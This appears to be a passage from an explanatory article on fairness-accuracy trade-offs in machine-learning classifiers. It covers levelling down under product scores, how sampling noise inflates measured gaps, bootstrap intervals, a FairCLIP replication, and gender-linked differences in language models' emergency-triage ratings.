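*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, describes another situation in which accuracy parity forces a loss. If accuracy can't improve for the worst-off group, the only way to equalize it is to reduce it for the others. But this limit often comes from the data or the model, and better data can raise it. The paper cites cases in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had.

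The model had room to improve on the African American English tweets. Ordinary training reached 84.5% accuracy, but the same type of network reached 87.3% with a different objective. Elzayn and Goldin found on four standard datasets that better predictions also ease the wider conflict between fairness measures.

A product score can discourage this kind of improvement. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of men and 80% of women correctly, which gives a score of 0.765. New data that raised women's accuracy to 82% would raise the score to 0.791. Lowering men's accuracy to 80% would raise it to 0.80, without the expense of new data. Collecting data gives the higher score only if it raises women's accuracy to about 83% or more.

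### Is the trade-off a myth?

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that no general trade-off exists, because the label a model predicts is only a stand-in for what people care about. An employer wants good employees but may train a model to find applicants who resemble past hires. A court wants to know who will reoffend, but the data record who was arrested again. Some research Cofone cites estimates that Black suspects are more than twice as likely as white suspects to be arrested. A correction that makes a model worse at predicting arrests could therefore make it better at predicting crimes.

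Cofone adds that many models usually have nearly the same accuracy but distribute their errors differently, so a developer can often find a fairer one at little cost. On this account, a real trade-off requires three conditions:

1. The definition of fairness doesn't itself refer to accuracy.
2. The label closely tracks what the model is supposed to predict.
3. The label isn't biased.

Detecting skin cancer can meet all three. A biopsy settles whether a mole is cancerous, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Requiring equal rates of positive predictions across skin tones would cause missed cancers, needless biopsies or both.

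The point about labels is sound, but the first condition is mistaken. Cofone holds that definitions based on error rates, such as equalized odds, can't conflict with accuracy. But error rates can be equal without being low, and even a coin flip satisfies equalized odds. Tomar's threshold optimizer aimed at equalized odds on the census data and lost accuracy on all four tasks.

The best evidence that accuracy and fairness often conflict comes from experiments that increase the weight on fairness step by step. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) reports such experiments on four datasets with eight measures of fairness, each a ratio between groups or between matched individuals. Accuracy tended to fall as fairness rose in all four datasets, and it fell further when a measure started further from parity. On medical data, small weights raised accuracy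 slightly before larger ones reduced it. Results on German credit data were erratic, probably because the dataset has only 1,000 records. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) also says that achieving fairness typically involves trade-offs.

Accuracy sometimes fell very little as parity improved. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, one setting raised the ratio between racial groups from at most 0.64 to 0.95, while accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.1%. This result is somewhat suspect. Programs that predict reoffending from these data are usually right about two thirds of the time, so the inputs may have revealed the outcome. The ratio also compares average predicted probabilities, which can change a lot without changing many yes-or-no decisions.

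Rahman and colleagues measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so their results don't refute Cofone's argument about biased labels. Measured accuracy usually falls when developers push for parity, and whether the fall harms anyone depends on the labels. Cofone accepts that a correction can also be too large or too small for the bias in the label. A product score uses accuracy measured against the same labels, so it counts the fall as a loss whether or not it harms anyone.

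### Choosing and training models by the score

A product score works reasonably well for choosing among finished models in these experiments. The penalty on the accuracy gap scores highest for toxic speech, and the new penalty scores highest for retinal images. For gender, ordinary training scores higher than the threshold optimizer. Some poor trade-offs, such as levelling down on the tweets, also score higher than ordinary training, but this does little harm when a better candidate is available.

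Training a model to maximize the score is riskier than using the score to choose from a list, because training can produce models that nobody would have listed. About 14% of the comments in the toxic-speech data are toxic. A classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would be correct for 86.3% of the comments about women and 85.0% of those about men. Its product score would be 0.846, higher than the 0.841 of the best classifier in the table on the same comments.

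The problem is worse when the parity term is a ratio of predictions. On older census data, Rahman and colleagues' ordinary model was 84.9% accurate, but its ratio between women and men was at most 0.49, so the product was at most about 0.42. About three quarters of people in those data had low incomes. A model that gave everyone the same 25% chance of a high income would therefore classify about three quarters of them correctly and have a ratio of 1, so its product would be about 0.75. Both of these useless models would score 0 on balanced accuracy corrected for chance, which Sahyouni and colleagues use in adjusted parity.

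With the plain product, each training step can raise even a useful model's score by making the better-served group's results worse, as the algebra of levelling down shows. Developers also often have to train on a smooth substitute for the measure they report, and improving the substitute may not improve that measure. In the toxic-speech study, the penalty on miss rates left an accuracy gap of 1.8 points between comments about women and men, compared with 0.3 points for the penalty designed for that gap.

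A score also becomes weaker evidence once people optimize for it. Barr and colleagues warn that models tuned to a benchmark may do well only on that benchmark. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes a case outside classification. Meta built a system to meet the fairness targets in a legal settlement about how it delivers advertisements for opportunities. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. The settlement allowed this because its targets didn't require total views to stay the same.

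The paper recommends that future rules address levelling down explicitly. A developer could address it in a classifier by maximizing the product only among models that are at least as accurate for both women and men as the ordinarily trained model. None of the three penalties in the toxic-speech study would meet this condition, because all of them reduced accuracy on comments about women. If accuracy for each group could fall by up to two points, the penalty on the accuracy gap would pass on the comments, but all three penalties would still fail on the tweets.

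## How much of a difference in score is noise?

A classifier that is equally accurate for women and men will almost never get exactly equal results on a finite test, because one group will happen to contain a few more hard cases. The gap is an absolute difference, so chance differences in either direction count as disparity instead of cancelling out. On average, this makes the measured gap too large and the product score too low.

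Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 0.90 for both genders, and the test includes 200 women and 200 men. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is:

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.90 × 0.10/200) = 0.03

Over many such tests, the signed difference between women's and men's accuracy averages zero, but its absolute value averages about 0.8 standard errors (the exact factor is √(2/π)), or 0.024. A perfectly even classifier would therefore average about 0.90 × 0.976, or 0.88, instead of 0.90. With 2,000 people of each gender, the average gap falls to 0.008 and the average score rises to 0.893.

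This bias is largest for the fairest classifiers. With 200 people of each gender, a true gap of 3 points appears as 3.5 points on average, while a true gap of 10 points is hardly inflated. Among the four invented classifiers, classifier 2 (84% accurate for everyone) has a true score of 0.84 and classifier 1 (95% for men, 85% for women) has 0.81. On a test of this size, their measured scores would average about 0.815 and 0.81, so noise would remove most of classifier 2's lead.

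The bias also grows when the parity term is calculated from only some of the people. If 40 of the 200 women and 40 of the 200 men are positive cases, and the classifier finds 90% of them in each group in the long run, the expected gap in true positive rates is 0.054.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common measures of disparity are biased upwards. In their simulations of 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures they tried overstated the true disparity. Small intersectional subgroups make this overstatement worse.

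The correction subtracts the variance expected from chance. For two groups, it subtracts the squared standard error from the squared gap, then takes the square root. A measured gap of 5 points with a standard error of 3 becomes √(25 − 9), or 4 points, and a gap smaller than its standard error becomes zero.

### How many people does it take to detect a gap?

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose measuring bias by the number of people a statistical test would need to detect it. The more people it needs, the less biased the classifier. For a test set divided into two equally large demographic groups with error rates ε₁ and ε₂, the formula is:

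N = ½ × [(z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]²

N is the number of people in each group. The two z values depend on how often the test may raise a false alarm and how often it may miss a real difference. Changing the z values multiplies every N by the same constant, so the classifiers' ranking stays the same.

The published figures fit a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, for which the z values are 1.645 and 1.282. With error rates of 10% and 20%, N is 213. A two-sided test, which suits cases where either gender could be worse off, would need an N of 261.

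The main result is that N can rank classifiers differently from both the difference and the ratio of their error rates. A 10-point gap needs 319 people per group when the error rates are 20% and 30%, but only 42 when they are 0% and 10%, so by this measure the same gap is more serious in a more accurate classifier. The same ratio is less serious in a more accurate classifier, because error rates of 20% and 40% need 88 people per group, while 5% and 10% need 463.

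Ivrissimtzis and colleagues applied the measure to published results for five face-recognition algorithms. These are the figures for white faces:

| Algorithm | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Gap (points) | Ratio of miss rates | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.67% | 86.22% | 9.56 | 1.69 | 279 |
| 2 | 89.44% | 96.56% | 7.11 | 3.07 | 205 |
| 3 | 90.11% | 97.11% | 7.00 | 3.42 | 193 |
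| 4 | 92.67% | 95.78% | 3.11 | 1.74 | 946 |
| 5 | 95.78% | 98.78% | 3.00 | 3.46 | 462 |

Algorithm 5 is the least biased by the gap, algorithm 1 by the ratio and algorithm 4 by N.

The measure treats the error rates as exact, so it can't show whether a measured gap is real. On Indian faces, algorithm 2 had true positive rates of 96.00% for women and 96.11% for men, which give an N of 536,364. The published rates are consistent with 900 test cases per group, so this gap is probably a single case, and one more correct answer for women would have made N infinite.

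The formula is more useful for planning a test. When error rates are around 10%, a two-sided test needs about 750 people of each gender to have a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, 4,700 for a 2-point gap and 19,000 for a 1-point gap.

### Putting an interval on a score

An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in a product score by resampling the test data, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw women at random from the women in the test, as many as it contains, allowing the same woman to come up more than once. Do the same for the men.
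2. Calculate accuracy, parity and their product for the people drawn, leaving the classifier's predictions unchanged.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Each draw should sample people rather than records. The shoulder-pain test had 9,700 video frames, but they came from a study of only 25 people, and a classifier tends to get frames of the same person right or wrong together. Resampling frames would make the score look far more certain than it is.

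Suppose a classifier is right about 88% of 200 women and 92% of 200 men. Its score is 0.90 × 0.96, or 0.864, with an interval from about 0.80 to 0.91. The interval covers only the variation due to which people happened to be in the test set. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness corrections in early warning systems, used 5,000 resamples in this way and notes that its intervals leave out the variation from retraining.

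The interval is biased upward even more than the measured gap, because resampling adds more random variation. For the perfectly even classifier tested on 200 people of each gender, the measured gap averages 0.024 and the resampled gap averages 0.034. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally well-served groups, none of the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true disparity of zero. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake videos of people talking, shows the same skew in real results. One detector's demographic parity measure was 5.63 across eight groups, near the bottom of its interval of 4.05 to 11.58.

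With two genders, the simplest remedy is to report a separate interval for the signed difference. In the example above, women's accuracy minus men's is −4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to +1.9. The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that the classifier serves women worse.

A difference that could be noise doesn't establish equality. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) simulated audits in which they knew whether a correction was warranted. Acting on the measured gap alone gave false alarms in 37% of the cases that needed no correction. A rule based only on statistical precision missed 45% of the cases that did need one. Combining the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the number of people brought both rates below 5%. In 38 audits of benchmark data, acting on the gap alone would have led to 32 corrections, while the combined rule recommended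 8 corrections and collecting more data in another 20 audits.

### Comparing two models on the same people

An evaluator comparing two models should use the same test set for both, and each resample should include the same people for both. The evaluator records the difference between the two scores for each resample and computes the interval from those differences. Both models tend to do worse on hard cases, so some of the random variation cancels out in the difference. Separate intervals for the two models can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

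*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies the method to changes in the demographic parity gap. It resamples 1,000 test documents 10,000 times, repeats the comparison with five random seeds, and counts how many of the five intervals include zero. Repeating the comparison matters for claims about a training method, because one lucky run can make the training method look better than it is.

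### The FairCLIP gains

FairCLIP adds a penalty when training CLIP, an image-and-text model, to make its similarity scores for different groups more alike. Bakker and colleagues reran the FairCLIP glaucoma experiments on two sizes of model, with three training runs for each version and a test set of 2,000 patients. They used both the official code and a corrected version, because the official code differed from the method described in the paper. The official code also selected the best model on the test set, which inflates results, so they selected it on separate validation data.

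The table shows equity-scaled AUC for gender, which is the overall AUC reduced when the AUC for women or men differs from it. The figures are for the smaller model and include the standard deviation over the three runs.

| | Original study | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained further without the penalty | 63.21 ± 0.83 | 65.62 ± 0.89 |
| FairCLIP, official code | 65.39 ± 2.39 | 62.10 ± 1.34 |
| FairCLIP, corrected code | – | 66.07 ± 2.00 |

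The original gain of 2.2 points became a loss of 3.5. The corrected code scored 0.4 points higher than ordinary training, much less than the variation between runs. On the larger model, an original gain of 2.1 points became a loss of 1.2. The penalty made the groups' similarity scores more alike, as intended, but diagnosis did not become fairer or more accurate overall. Tests on 10,954 face photographs showed no clear gain either.

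The original gain was weak evidence because it was only about 1.5 standard errors, given the spread of its three runs. Scores for ordinary training differed by 2.4 points between the two studies, more than the gain claimed for FairCLIP, even though ordinary training has no fairness penalty to get wrong.

### Random answers and gendered answers

Language models add another source of noise because they may answer the same question differently when asked again. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five models 9,346 pairs of descriptions of emergency patients and asked them to rate the urgency of each case from 1 to 5. The two descriptions in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name.

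When Gemini-3-Flash processed the same 500 descriptions twice, at a setting meant to remove randomness, only 2 of the 499 usable answers changed (0.4%), compared with 11.7% after the swap of name and gender. This check for random changes covered only one model and used a different hosting service from the main test.

Random changes should give the woman the less urgent rating as often as the man. The direction ratio divides the number of pairs where the woman got the less urgent rating by the number where the man did, so pure noise gives a ratio near 1. The intervals come from resampling pairs.

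| Model | Pairs with different answers | Same, with name, gender and age removed | Direction ratio before removal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) |

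The middle column, which Young and Matthews present as a test of hiding patients' identities, may also show how noisy each model is. With identifying details removed, the two descriptions in a pair should be identical, so any remaining differences should be random. If so, some models are far noisier than the 0.4% measured for Gemini.

DeepSeek gave the two patients in a pair different answers about equally often whether or not it could see their gender. When it could see gender, it gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man, compared with a ratio of 1.00 when it couldn't. Gender therefore seems to have affected the direction of the differences more than their number. After subtracting the pairs that favored the woman from those that favored the man, the net disadvantage for women was about 4.4% of pairs for DeepSeek and 1.7% for Gemini. Nemotron changed its answers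 nearly four times as often as Gemini, but its net effect was about the same size as Gemini's and went against men.

Repeating identical text doesn't show how irrelevant edits affect a model's answers. When Young and Matthews replaced a patient's name with another of the same gender, Gemini changed 18.5% of its answers, more than after the original gender swap. Those runs also used the other hosting service, which may have caused some of the changes, but they are still a reason not to attribute all of the 11.7% to gender.

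### How large must a difference be?

The table gives approximate thresholds for the simplest product score, which is average accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy gap. Chance alone would produce a score difference larger than the threshold about 5% of the time. The thresholds assume that both models are about 90% accurate and have small real gaps in the same direction. The third column also assumes that, for about 10% of people, exactly one of the two models is right.

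| People of each gender | Average score of a perfectly even, 90% accurate model | Threshold, both models tested on the same people | Threshold, models tested on different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.878 | 0.064 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| 2,000 | 0.893 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.897 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

A lead of 0.02 therefore means little on a test with a few hundred people of each gender, is borderline with 2,000, and probably real with 10,000. If the models differ on only 4% of people, the thresholds in the third column fall by more than a third. If parity compares true positive rates and a fifth of people are positive cases, the threshold for a test with 1,000 people of each gender is almost 0.06.

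Comparing many models requires a higher threshold for the difference in score, because one of them is likely to score well by chance. For 20 comparisons, Young and Matthews lowered the significance level from 0.05 to 0.0025. With 1,000 people of each gender, the same change would raise the threshold from 0.029 to 0.044.

Intervals also help identify pass-or-fail verdicts that a minor technical change might reverse. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, with a pass mark of 0.05. Of the 17 verdicts whose intervals contained the pass mark, 6 changed, and none of the other 43 did.
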